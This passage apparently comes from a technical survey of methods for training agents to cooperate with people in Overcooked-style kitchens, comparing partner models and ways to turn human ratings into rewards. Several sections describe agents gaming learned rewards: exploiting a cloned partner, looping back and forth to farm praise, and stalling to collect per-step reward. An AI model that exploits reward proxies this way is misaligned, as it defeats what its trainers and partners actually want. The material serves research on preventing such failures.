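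Fictitious co-play doesn't use recordings of people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting weights. They kept three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. Separate training runs settle on different conventions, and the earlier versions play like less skilled partners. A new agent then practised with all 96 partners, whose policies were fixed, so it had to adapt to them. When paired with a proxy human, the new agent's team made 10.6 deliveries per episode, compared with 4.7 if the agent had practised only with fully trained partners.

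In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered more soups than teams with an agent trained with a cloned human. People also preferred this agent, though the difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The study also supports collecting people's judgements as well as scores, because people clearly preferred the agent trained with the clone to one trained in a conventional population, even though the two did not differ significantly in deliveries.

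Every partner in fictitious co-play wants the same thing, namely points. Yu and colleagues designed hidden-utility self-play to relax this assumption. Each simulated partner gets a private reward, calculated by counting events in the game and giving each kind of event a weight:

$$R_w(s,a^A,a^H)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a^A,a^H)$$

Here $\phi_k$ records whether event $k$ has just happened, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and $w_k$ is how much this partner values it. The toy partner who likes delivering would have a weight of 20 on every delivered soup and a further 6 on soups they deliver themselves. The method draws many sets of weights at random. For each set, it trains a partner to maximise the private reward alongside a second player that maximises the task reward. It then discards partners whose event counts are too similar and trains the final agent with a mix of the remaining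 partners and partners rewarded only for points.

The advantage of this method depends on the partner. With models trained to imitate people in Coordination Ring, it scored 160 and fictitious co-play scored 161. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, it scored 278 and the three rival methods scored between 16 and 23. Sixty people, divided among five kitchens, then played with the agents. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, the new agent added a tomato to a pot that already held some about 1.4 times per game, while the rival agents never did. When people chose onions, it scored about as well as the others, so preparing for unusual preferences did little to reduce its performance. However, someone has to list in advance the events that people might care about, such as being hurried.

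### Sampling many styles of partner

Cloning averages over people who play differently, a weakness that more data won't fix. Suppose the six collected soups in the earlier example came from people who always collect, and the four others from people who never do. The clone learns to collect each soup with probability 0.6, regardless of what it did with the last one, although nobody plays like that. With a real partner, an agent could tell from the first soup whether the partner will collect the second, but practising with the clone gives it no reason to learn this.

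GAMMA, the method introduced in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, adds a hidden code $z$ that stands for a partner's style. It trains two networks together. An encoder reads a recorded episode $\tau$ and estimates the code, and a decoder predicts each action from the code and the partner's play so far, written $h_t$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_t \ln p(a_t\mid z,h_t)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

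The first term is the cloning objective with the code as an extra input. The second term, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it does so. A code drawn at random from that curve therefore usually gives a usable partner. The agent practices with a newly drawn partner in each episode, and the partner's code stays the same throughout the episode.

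The recordings can come from people, simulated agents or both. When human data are scarce, the developer can train the networks on simulated play, adjust them with the human recordings, and then draw codes from around the average human code. The study tested these options with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a harder version with two ingredients. The table shows average team scores with people. The "varied population" consists of self-play agents that earned a bonus for acting differently from one another.

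| Whom the agent practised with | Counter Circuit | Two-ingredient version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play population | 26 | 34 |
| Partners generated from that population | 58 | 65 |
| Varied population | 76 | 64 |
| Partners generated from the varied population | 81 | 88 |
| Cloned human | 54 | 85 |
| Partners generated from human recordings | 60 | 78 |
| Partners generated from the varied population, adjusted to human recordings | 91 | 93 |

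Generated partners usually helped, and combining both sources of data gave the best results. The paper reports gains of 60% and 43% for the combination, but its gains over the strongest alternative without generated partners were 20% and 9%, and the 9% gain was not statistically significant. With human recordings alone, the generated partners did better than the clone in one kitchen but not in the other, perhaps because a few dozen games contain too few styles to learn from.

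The table also contradicts Strouse and colleagues, because the cloned human was a much better training partner than fictitious co-play. Each study compared its favoured method with a weaker version of the alternative than it could have used. Strouse and colleagues cloned people from about a third as much data per kitchen as Carroll and colleagues had used. The GAMMA study built its fictitious co-play population from 8 self-play agents instead of 32. Population size probably explains only part of the difference, because in Strouse and colleagues' own tests a population of 8 reduced deliveries by only about 1.5 out of 10.6. The two-ingredient kitchen also favours human data, because people try both soups while a population trained for points may settle on one. A developer with a simple task and no recordings can reasonably start with a population, but recording people becomes more worthwhile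 as the number of ways to do the task increases.

A generative model cannot produce a style of play that is missing from its data. One population in the study never learned to use tomatoes, so partners generated from it didn't use them either, and the resulting agent scored only 35 with people in the two-ingredient kitchen.

### Working out the partner's strategy during play

An agent that has practised with many partners may learn to adapt without being told how. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 make the adaptation explicit. TALENTS, from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), sorts the codes of a generative model into groups, each representing one strategy, and trains the agent to respond to each group. During play, it keeps a weight $w_c$ for every strategy $c$ and updates it after each of the partner's actions:

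$$\tilde w_c\propto w_c\,p(a\mid s,c)^{\eta},\qquad w_c\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

The first step raises the weight of strategies that predicted the action well, at a speed set by $\eta$. With $\eta=1$, this step is Bayes' rule. The second step shares a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight equally among all $K$ strategies, in case the partner changes strategy.

Suppose there are two strategies, filling pots and delivering, $\eta$ is 1, and each action is four times as likely under the strategy the partner is following. After ten pot-filling actions, the odds under Bayes' rule alone are about a million to one in favour of filling pots. If the partner then switches to delivering, it takes ten delivery actions to bring the odds back to even. With $\alpha=0.02$, the agent favours delivering after three delivery actions.

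In an online study with 119 participants, TALENTS earned higher team scores than GAMMA and an agent trained directly with a population. People also trusted it more than the population-trained agent and found the teamwork more fluent. With simulated partners, it did poorly in a version of Forced Coordination because it had practised with many unhelpful partners and so had few deliveries to learn from. It can only recognise strategies similar to those in its training data, which came entirely from simulated agents.

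*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* splits the agent into one part that watches the partner and picks one of five or six skills, and another that carries out the skill. Training includes a bonus for making the skills produce different actions, because otherwise they tend to become the same. In a test with 24 people, the agent's average scores were 30% to 75% higher than those of an earlier two-part agent, depending on the kitchen. The study did not test any other agent with people, so it is unclear how the method compares with TALENTS or with a well-built population.

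Identifying the partner's strategy is only useful if the agent acts on it. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) studied agents in which a language model chooses the next job, such as washing dishes. Two of these agents identified their partner's current job about equally often (79% and 78% of the time in an open kitchen), but one of them interrupted its own job when the partner did something unexpected. When that agent's estimate was right, it chose or continued an unsuitable job 20% of the time. The other agent did so 41% of the time when its estimate was right. All the partners were simulated, and either TALENTS or GAMMA outscored the interrupting agent in seven of nine settings. The language models were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, so newer ones may narrow the gap with TALENTS and GAMMA.

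These methods infer how a partner is working. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) also infers what the partner is trying to achieve, applying the idea behind the paperclip game by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at a large scale. In its Minecraft game, an assistant helps a person build something without being told what it is. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, too many to keep a weight for each, so the assistant uses a neural network to predict the person's next actions and the rewards. It searches through possible continuations before it moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess. In a study with people, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. The approach depends on a good model of how people act on their goals, since the assistant has to infer the goal from their actions.

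### Partners who learn, and situations nobody recorded

People change as they play. In the GAMMA study, about half the participants described themselves as new to Overcooked, and team scores rose from one round to the next. An ordinary clone plays the hundredth episode just as it played the first, so an agent that practises with it has no reason to keep putting soups on the same side of the counter, where a person would soon learn to expect them. Carroll and colleagues noticed the same limit in their own agent, and suspected that its lead over self-play agents was smaller because people learned to work around those agents' habits. Hidden-utility self-play doesn't remove the problem, since Yu and colleagues prove only that a suitable private reward can reproduce any fixed human policy. TALENTS can follow a partner who switches strategy, but the partners it trains with keep one strategy for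 a whole episode.

Training can also worsen the problems caused by gaps in the recordings. Yang and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning rewards the agent for finding situations in which the clone is unusually helpful, even though these situations may never arise between two people. The agent can then score well with the clone by relying on behaviour no person would show. Carroll and colleagues saw an extreme case when they replaced reinforcement learning with a planner that computed its moves from the clone's exact predictions. When paired with the proxy human, the planner often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the episode and earned little or nothing.

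To fix this, they suggest recording people playing with the current agent, retraining the clone on those games, and repeating the process. These recordings show how people respond and adapt to this particular agent, which recordings of two people playing together cannot show. The developer has to bring people back for every round, and can ask them to rate the agent while they are there.

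## Collecting ratings and converting them into rewards

A developer who brings people back to play with the agent has to decide who will rate it, how much play each rating will cover, and what form the ratings will take. These choices limit how the developer can use the ratings. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step, but a person may have given one score for 400 steps, or a thumbs down that came half a second late. To convert such ratings into rewards for each step, the developer has to assume something about what the rater meant, and each conversion method rests on a different assumption.

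### Partners and observers

The partner knows best what working with the agent is like. In the toy kitchen, an observer who sees five quick deliveries has good reason to give the agent a high score, even if the partner wanted to deliver some of the soups. But the partner is also busy cooking, while an observer can pause and rewind a recording, and several observers can rate the same episode.

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) had observers rate an agent that carries out a person's instructions in a simulated playhouse. The observers marked moments when the agent made progress or a mistake, about 14 times in a five-minute episode. They could recognize these moments because the agent's partner had stated the goal. Observers have much less information when a partner wants to deliver the soup but doesn't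 say so.

The main methods for converting ratings into rewards come from experiments in which the rater only watched and, in most cases, the agent worked alone. These experiments don't show how well the methods handle ratings from someone who is playing at the same time.

### Whole episodes and single moments

A rating of a whole episode requires only one answer and can cover things that take time to show, such as whether the partner got a fair share of the deliveries. But the developer cannot tell from it which of the agent's 400 actions led to the rating.

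Rating a single moment narrows down which action the person is judging, although people need time to react. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) give the usual delay as 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a rating arrived 6 to 24 actions after the one it was about. They credited each rating to the action six steps earlier, and to the actions before that with steadily decreasing weight.

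Short clips are easy to judge and contain few actions, but a three-second clip cannot show who ends up delivering most of the soups.

### Thumbs and scores

A score from 0 to 10 can carry more information than a thumbs up or down, if people use the scale consistently. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* with 90 online workers who watched a robot arm try to press a button. Half of them rated each three-second clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Everyone rated 200 clips, and they weren't told that the second hundred repeated the first. The table shows how often people gave a clip the same rating twice. The last column gives the agreement expected if people answered at random, with every option equally likely.

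| Ratings that count as the same | Agreement found | Agreement from random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad, exact match | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

People who gave scores were about as consistent as people who gave a thumbs up or down, if the developer treats a 6 and an 8 as the same answer. The eleven-option scale therefore has fewer than eleven usable levels. Scoring took almost no extra time, since both groups took just under half an hour.

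Scores also varied more between sessions and between people than thumbs did. Of the 45 people who gave scores, 27 rated significantly differently in the second session than in the first, compared with 15 of the 45 who gave thumbs. A typical person's scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the other raters, versus 58% for thumbs. A developer who pools raw scores from many people will mistake some of this variation in how people rate for differences between agents.

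The researchers then trained one robot controller on each person's ratings. Controllers trained on raw scores, with the midpoint of 5 subtracted, earned on average about 0.9 points less than those trained on thumbs, on a scale from −50 to 14. The researchers also used a filter called STEADY to correct for how each person used the rating scale. It sorts each person's scores into a good group and a bad group and gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one of them. Controllers trained on the filtered scores earned 4.2 points more than those trained on thumbs.

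The best number of options is probably in between. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested two to eight categories, with one of the researchers rating a simulated running robot. Three to seven categories worked better than two or eight. With one expert rater and three training runs per setting, this is limited evidence for a general rule, but it fits the finding that people cannot reliably tell neighbouring scores apart.

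### Continuous feedback

Raters can also give scores continuously, without clicking. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), people hovered a mouse over a scale while they watched an agent learn. The mouse's position gave a value between −1 and 1 at each step. The researchers shifted the feedback by one or two seconds, depending on the game, to allow for reaction time. They chose the delay by trying the system themselves.

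Fifty people with no training in the method guided agents in a bowling game, a search for treasure in a maze, and a game of hide-and-seek. With ten minutes of guidance, agents in the treasure and hide-and-seek games achieved success rates up to 30% higher than agents trained with the same algorithm but no human feedback, and matched those agents' performance in half the training time. The guidance made little difference in bowling. The 15 people who scored highest on tests of skills such as reaction speed and mental rotation trained better agents than the group as a whole.

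A person can give many ratings in ten minutes, but what they mean by a given rating changes over time. Ji and Chen (2025, *Pref-GUIDE*) reanalysed the data from these 50 people and found that similar behaviour often received very different ratings. They suggest that early in training people reward an agent for exploring at all, and later expect it to head for the goal. A network trained to predict the ratings then learns from contradictory examples.

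### Scores and comparisons

Raters use scales differently, but a generous rater and a harsh one can still agree about which of two clips is better. Asking people to compare clips therefore avoids this problem. However, a comparison cannot show that both clips were bad, and it takes longer to make than a rating.

White and colleagues tested both methods with 20 people, who each spent half an hour rating single clips and half an hour comparing pairs. The clips lasted one to two seconds. People gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and they found comparing more demanding and more discouraging. They were evenly split on which method they preferred. In the two tasks with a measurable score, agents trained on the ratings did at least as well as those trained on the comparisons.

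Each rating in that study was either good or bad, so it carried no more information than a choice between two clips. Ratings had the advantage because people could give them faster. The advantage was largest for the running robot, where the paired clips looked very similar and a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating.

Comparing episodes is even harder when a person takes part in the task. Abramson and colleagues found that two free-form episodes with different rooms, conversations and goals were too dissimilar to compare. Starting both episodes from the same situation helps only briefly, because the person and the agent soon act differently in each one. In Overcooked-AI, an observer who prefers one of two episodes may be responding to the human cook's actions rather than the agent's.

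### Paying the score as a reward

The simplest conversion adjusts each score for the rater's habits and spreads it over the episode. If rater $i$ gives score $y$ to an episode of $T$ steps, the reward at each step is

$$r_t=\frac{z}{T},\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that rater's scores. Suppose someone whose scores average 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.8, gives an episode a 4. The adjusted score is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which comes to about 0.0016 a step over 400 steps. From a rater with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the same 4 would become −1.

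This adjustment assumes that raters differ only in how they use the scale. If a rater met only good agents, their high average reflects the agents, and subtracting it removes real information. Developers can reduce this problem by giving every rater a similar mix of agents.

Giving every step the same reward also rewards mistakes. If the agent blocked its partner twice during the episode, both collisions receive 0.0016, just like the helpful moves around them. Episodes with fewer collisions should get higher scores on average, so the algorithm can eventually learn to distinguish collisions from helpful moves, but this may take far more episodes than people are willing to rate.

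Developers therefore often train a reward model to predict a reward for each step, but the total reward can then depend on the length of the episode. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.0016 for a typical step. An agent that finishes the job in 100 steps collects 0.16, while one that takes 400 steps collects 0.64. Positive rewards for ordinary steps can thus unintentionally encourage agents to work slowly. Overcooked episodes have a fixed length, so agents can't collect more reward by prolonging them.

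Ratings of single moments can create a similar incentive even in an episode of fixed length. Suppose an observer gives +1 for each step toward the pot and −0.5 for each step away from it. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent five steps away earns 4.9 by walking straight there, but about 25 by stepping forward and back indefinitely. MacGlashan and colleagues call such loops positive reward cycles and report that they occurred in earlier studies that treated human feedback as reward. A human rater would soon object to the pacing, but a reward model trained without examples of it would keep rewarding it.

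GUIDE also uses the human value as reward, adding it to the reward from the game. In the two maze games, the agent could not increase its total reward by staying in the maze to collect praise. It lost one point at every step until it reached its target, and the human value could never exceed 1, so even constant praise could only cancel the penalty.

### TAMER: predicting the rating of an action

TAMER avoids reward cycles by not adding ratings up over time. As Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, explain, it uses supervised learning to fit a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts how a person would rate action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent then picks the action with the highest predicted rating:

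$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\hat H(s,a')$$

If the model predicts 0.6 for passing a soup across the counter and −0.2 for delivering it, the agent passes the soup, regardless of what ratings it would receive afterwards. The justification is that people already think ahead when they rate. Someone who approves of passing the soup has considered that the partner will probably collect it, so an agent that also added up later ratings would count the same benefit several times.

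Knox and colleagues tested this reasoning in a game where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent learned from the task reward and from ten episodes of ratings by one of two researchers. In one version, the algorithm added the predicted rating to the task reward, so it also summed ratings over future steps. In the other, the predicted rating influenced only the choice of the next action. Both versions improved as soon as the ratings began. But the first version's performance collapsed within 50 episodes after the ratings stopped and took about another hundred to recover. The second version consistently did better than the algorithm without ratings.

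TAMER depends on raters who think ahead. If a rater gives the agent a low rating for walking away from a finished soup, the agent learns not to walk away, even when it was fetching the dish that the soup needed. In earlier experiments with the same car and with Tetris, TAMER agents at first learned much faster than ordinary reinforcement learning agents, but many of the ordinary agents later overtook them because people's ratings had taught decent play but not the best play.

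GUIDE's agents outperformed an updated version of TAMER by as much as 50% in the maze games. But GUIDE's agents also received rewards from the game, while the TAMER agents learned from human feedback alone, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap came from TAMER ignoring future ratings.

TAMER has a second weakness when people praise the same action less strongly over time. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using many quick rewards, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it began to move. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 4 for staying and 3 for moving. If a single reward of 1 for staying moves that prediction halfway from 4 to 1, it falls to 2.5, and the agent now prefers to move. The trainer meant the 1 as approval, but TAMER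 used it to correct its estimate of 4.

### COACH: comparing an action with the agent's usual behaviour

COACH, the alternative that MacGlashan and colleagues developed, interprets praise as a sign that the agent did better than usual. Its formal counterpart is the advantage of an action:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is its expected return if it follows $\pi$ from state $s$ onward.

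Suppose the partner in the toy kitchen always collects the soups and values each of their own deliveries at 6 extra points. Passing is then worth 104 to this partner, and delivering is worth 100. The table shows how the ideal ratings change as the agent learns to pass.

| How often the agent passes | Value of its usual behaviour | Rating for passing | Rating for delivering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.4 | +3.6 | −0.4 |
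| 50% | 102 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| 90% | 103.6 | +0.4 | −3.6 |

Praise for passing fades as it becomes normal. TAMER would treat the fading praise as bad news, but COACH is designed for it. A rating $f$ changes the weights $\theta$ of the agent's policy directly:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha f\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The last term is the change in the weights that makes action $a$ more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Any positive rating, however small, reinforces the action, and the absence of a rating leaves the policy unchanged.

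To test whether people rate this way, the researchers asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest path that avoided certain cells. For the first two episodes, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout path. People rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. On average, they rated the first step of that path +9.8 if their dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably, and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

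The experiment shows that people judge an action against what they have seen the agent do before, but the results fit the advantage formula less well. The dog that had behaved acceptably before was repeating that behavior, so its advantage was close to zero, yet it received the lowest average rating. Perhaps people were losing patience with a dog that did not improve. The ratings of the acceptable and good dogs did not differ significantly, so people may instead have rated both against the best path.

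One of the researchers used COACH to teach the wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three of them and failed at the two that combined simpler behaviours. A trainer who knows the algorithm can give exactly the feedback it is designed to use, so this result is weak evidence of what ordinary partners could teach.

COACH also makes ratings hard to reuse. Praise for a roundabout path is correct while the agent is still bad, but misleading once it has improved. A developer who trains a reward model on stored ratings from early training therefore mixes judgements made against different standards. This is a particular problem in shared tasks, because the partner's play changes along with the agent's, which changes the value of the agent's usual behaviour.

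### Fitting rating classes

Rating-based reinforcement learning is designed for stored ratings. The method by White and colleagues trains a reward model on clips that people have sorted into classes such as bad, neutral and good. The model predicts a reward for each step and adds these up, and the method then rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. For a clip with a rescaled total of $g$, the predicted probability of class $i$ is

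$$P(i)=\frac{e^{-k(g-B_i)(g-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(g-B_j)(g-B_{j+1})}}$$

$B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$ are the boundaries of class $i$, and $k$ sets how sharply the model separates the classes. Training minimises $-\ln P(i)$, where $i$ is the class the person chose. The boundaries come from the ratings, so if someone rated three of ten clips bad, the first boundary lies just above the three lowest predicted totals. The method therefore adapts to harsh and generous raters without a separate correction.

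For example, suppose the boundaries are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and a clip's total is 0.8. With $k=10$, the model gives probabilities of 0.01 for bad, 0.33 for neutral and 0.66 for good. With $k=1$, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.36 and 0.39, so the modeled rater is barely better than chance.

The formula loses differences within a class because the training loss favours one particular total for each class, which may not fit the rater's real preferences. This pulls two good clips toward the same value even if one was much better. White and colleagues explain that a class is most probable when the total lies in the middle of its range, but the top class is most probable at the end of the scale. In the example, the probability of good is 0.74 at the middle of its range (0.85) and 0.89 at the top (1.0).

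Another difficulty is that almost everything the agent does early in training is bad, so the model has hundreds of bad clips and very few good ones to learn from. It needs both to learn the difference between good and bad behavior, which matters later in training.

*Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) replaced the product in the exponent with the squared distance from the middle of the class. The product equals that squared distance minus the square of half the class's width, so the two formulas give identical probabilities when all classes are equally wide. The new formula only removes an advantage that wide classes had. In tests with simulated raters, $k$ near 1 worked well in most cases. Changing the activation function, a standard component of neural networks, more than doubled the reward in one task with two classes, from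 130 to almost 300. Engineering choices can therefore matter as much as the choice of conversion method, which is a reason for caution when a study reports a modest advantage for its own method.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) points out that the original loss penalises a wrong class without regard to how far it is from the right one. The paper proposes also training the model to predict the rating as a number, so that the penalty is larger for mistaking very good for very bad than for mistaking it for good. This brings back the assumption that the steps between classes have meaningful sizes.

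Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, use the ratings both to learn a reward and to penalize the agent during policy training for behaving like the clips in any class below the highest. The penalty is largest for the lowest class. In a shared task, this could penalize the agent for sensible moves that went wrong only because of what its partner did.

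*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) removes the class boundaries. Its method, R4, draws one episode from each rating class, ranks the episodes by predicted return, and compares the ranks with the ratings. Suppose three episodes have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the average squared difference, $(1+0+1)/3\approx0.67$, and it falls to zero when the order is right. The actual method uses ranks that change smoothly, so that the algorithm can calculate which way to adjust the model. Episodes with the same rating are never ranked against each other, so the model can give them different returns.

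Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimises this loss if and only if it orders the classes correctly. The older loss can exclude the reward function that the rater has in mind. The proof assumes ratings without errors, but the people who watched the robot arm changed their verdict on about a quarter of the clips. R4 still outperformed the original method with real human ratings in two simulated robot tasks, although the results varied considerably between participants. R4 also lets raters add or merge classes during training, which suits people whose standards rise as the agent improves.

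### Comparing pairs

For comparisons, the standard conversion is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each clip a utility $U$, usually the sum of its predicted rewards, and calculates the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B from the difference:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(U(A)-U(B)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(A)-U(B))}}$$

If the utilities are 1.2 and 0.4, the probability of preferring A is 0.69. The training loss for one answer is

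$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(U(\text{preferred})-U(\text{other})\big)$$

The loss is 0.37 if the person chooses A and 1.17 if they choose B. In the second case, training moves the two utilities closer together or reverses their order.

The model assumes that people make fewer mistakes as the difference in utility between two clips grows, in the same way for every pair and every person. It also determines only the differences between utilities, so comparisons of equally long clips cannot rule out a small bonus for every step, which would again reward an agent for being slow. The developer has to prevent this another way, for instance by adding a small penalty for each step.

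Ji and Chen use this model to deal with raters whose standards drift. They take ten successive values from GUIDE's mouse feedback, covering five seconds, and turn them into 45 pairs. The moment with the higher value in each pair counts as preferred, but the pair counts as a tie if the values differ by less than 5% of the scale. If a rater gave a certain move 0.6 in the first minute and 0.1 in the eighth, a model that predicts values directly would learn to predict about 0.35, whereas the pairs never compare the first minute with the eighth.

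This conversion outperformed direct prediction of the values when the raters gave good feedback. However, it never pairs distant moments. In a kitchen, five seconds may be long enough to compare two ways of approaching a pot, but not two ways of dividing the work. The 45 pairs also come from only ten judgements, so one careless judgement affects nine pairs.

To reduce the influence of careless raters, Ji and Chen train a separate reward model for each person and have the models vote on every pair. Agents trained on the combined votes did well even though individual raters varied, and in the more complex games they outperformed agents trained on a reward designed by experts. Voting suits a task such as finding treasure, where everyone wants the same thing. In the toy kitchen, half the partners want to deliver and half do not, so the vote on whether the agent should pass the soup would tie,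 even though almost every partner has a clear preference.

### Comparing moments of one episode

Abramson and colleagues adapted the Bradley-Terry model to episodes that are too different to compare. They treat each mark on a recording as a comparison between an earlier and a later moment of the same episode. A positive mark means that the rater prefers the later moment, and a negative mark that the rater prefers the earlier one. The loss has the same form as before:

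$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(U(x_{\text{preferred}})-U(x_{\text{other}})\big)$$

Here $x_t$ stands for everything the agent has observed up to time $t$, and $U$ is a network that estimates how well the episode is going. Training uses pairs of moments with one or more marks of the same kind between them, and skips pairs with both positive and negative marks in between. The reward for each step is the change in utility:

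$$r_t=U(x_{t+1})-U(x_t)$$

Suppose the agent picks up an onion, drops it in the partner's way, and then puts it in the pot. If the utility goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.2 and finally to 1.0, the agent receives rewards of +0.5, −0.3 and +0.8, which add up to 1.0, the total change over the episode. This turns an observer's click into a reward for the steps around it, so the observer doesn't have to choose a number. In early tests, a model trained to predict the marks themselves gave weaker results.

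Rewarding changes in utility removes the reward cycles. An agent that steps toward the pot and back again ends at the utility it started from, so its gains and losses cancel. Waiting brings no reward because the utility does not change. The cancellation is slightly inexact when the algorithm discounts later rewards. With a factor of 0.99, gaining 0.3 now and losing it one step later still leaves 0.003. Cancellation also requires the network to give the same estimate when the agent returns to where it started. If the estimate rose each time the agent picked up an onion, the agent would be rewarded for picking up the same onion again and again.

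The method weights every mark equally, so blocking the partner for a moment counts as much as ruining a soup. It can also make an agent short-sighted, as Abramson and colleagues acknowledge. If raters often mark a detour as a step backwards, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach the goal. The agent could learn to avoid passing soups for the same reason, since a rater may see a soup on the counter as a delay and mark the pass down before the partner collects the soup.

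### Several types of feedback in one experiment

Most studies compare a new conversion with one or two older ones. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback in ten simulated tasks, mostly walking robots and driving. The types were scores from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations of good behaviour, corrections of bad behaviour, descriptions that assign a value to a group of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between such groups. For scores and descriptions, the reward model was trained to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the feedback. The other types were converted into pairs for the Bradley-Terry model, for instance by treating a demonstration as preferable to random behaviour.

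No type of feedback was best on every task. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally produced the best agents, but demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot. Ordinary comparisons are the most common choice, but other types matched or beat them across the tasks. Adding errors to the feedback made reward models trained on scores or comparisons much less accurate, while those trained on descriptions lost less accuracy.

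A reward model's accuracy predicted the quality of the resulting agent poorly. Some reward models for a four-legged robot agreed closely with the true reward but produced mediocre agents, while models with low agreement for a humanoid robot produced agents nearly as good as the experts. Averaging the predictions of all six reward models worked as well as the best single type for one running robot, but no better than the average single type for a two-legged walker.

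Every rating in this comparison came from a program with access to the true reward. The simulation included random errors, but it did not model raters whose standards rise as the agent improves or who lose patience with it. It also used 10,000 items of each feedback type, regardless of how long a person would take to provide one. The results are therefore better evidence about the conversions than about how people would give feedback.

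The good results with demonstrations and corrections may not fully carry over to a shared task, because recordings of a person cooking beside the agent show only what that person did as the partner. To demonstrate the agent's role, someone has to play it, and even then the recordings show how that player chose to cook, which may not be how the partner wanted them to cook.

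## Training the agent with the partner model and the rating reward

Without a reward model, the agent has no reason to choose a slower plan that people would enjoy more. It also needs a partner model to predict whether a well-liked plan will work with a real partner.

### The combined procedure

The developer needs some recordings of play and a first batch of ratings, and then repeats six steps:

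1. Fit the partner model $\hat\pi_\phi$ to the recorded actions.
2. Fit the reward model $\hat r_\psi$ to the ratings.
3. Simulate episodes in which the partner model chooses the other player's moves.
4. At each step, give the agent the task reward plus $\lambda$ times the reward model's score for what the two players just did.
5. Use reinforcement learning to increase this total until it stops improving.
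6. Have people play with the new agent, record their actions, collect ratings of the same episodes, and return to step 1.

In steps 3 to 5, the algorithm searches for the policy with the highest combined return:

$$\max_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a^A_t,a^H_t)+\lambda\,\hat r_\psi(s_t,a^A_t,a^H_t)\big)\Big],\qquad a^H_t\sim\hat\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid s_t)$$

The reward model takes both players' actions as input because people may rate a pass differently depending on whether the partner collects the soup. The agent can therefore earn reward for things the partner would have done anyway, a problem that measures of human gain are meant to correct.

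Experiments have mostly covered parts of this loop. Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with a cloned partner but used no ratings. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson and colleagues trained on people's ratings but mainly replayed recordings of people instead of using a partner model.

### How many points a rating is worth

The weight $\lambda$ sets how many task points one rating unit is worth. In the toy kitchen, suppose the reward model predicts a rating of 2.0 for an episode in which the agent takes every soup to the serving area itself, and 4.5 for one in which it passes them. If the partner always collects them, the total reward is $100+2.0\lambda$ for taking the soups and $80+4.5\lambda$ for passing them. Passing gives the higher reward when $\lambda$ exceeds 8 points per rating unit.

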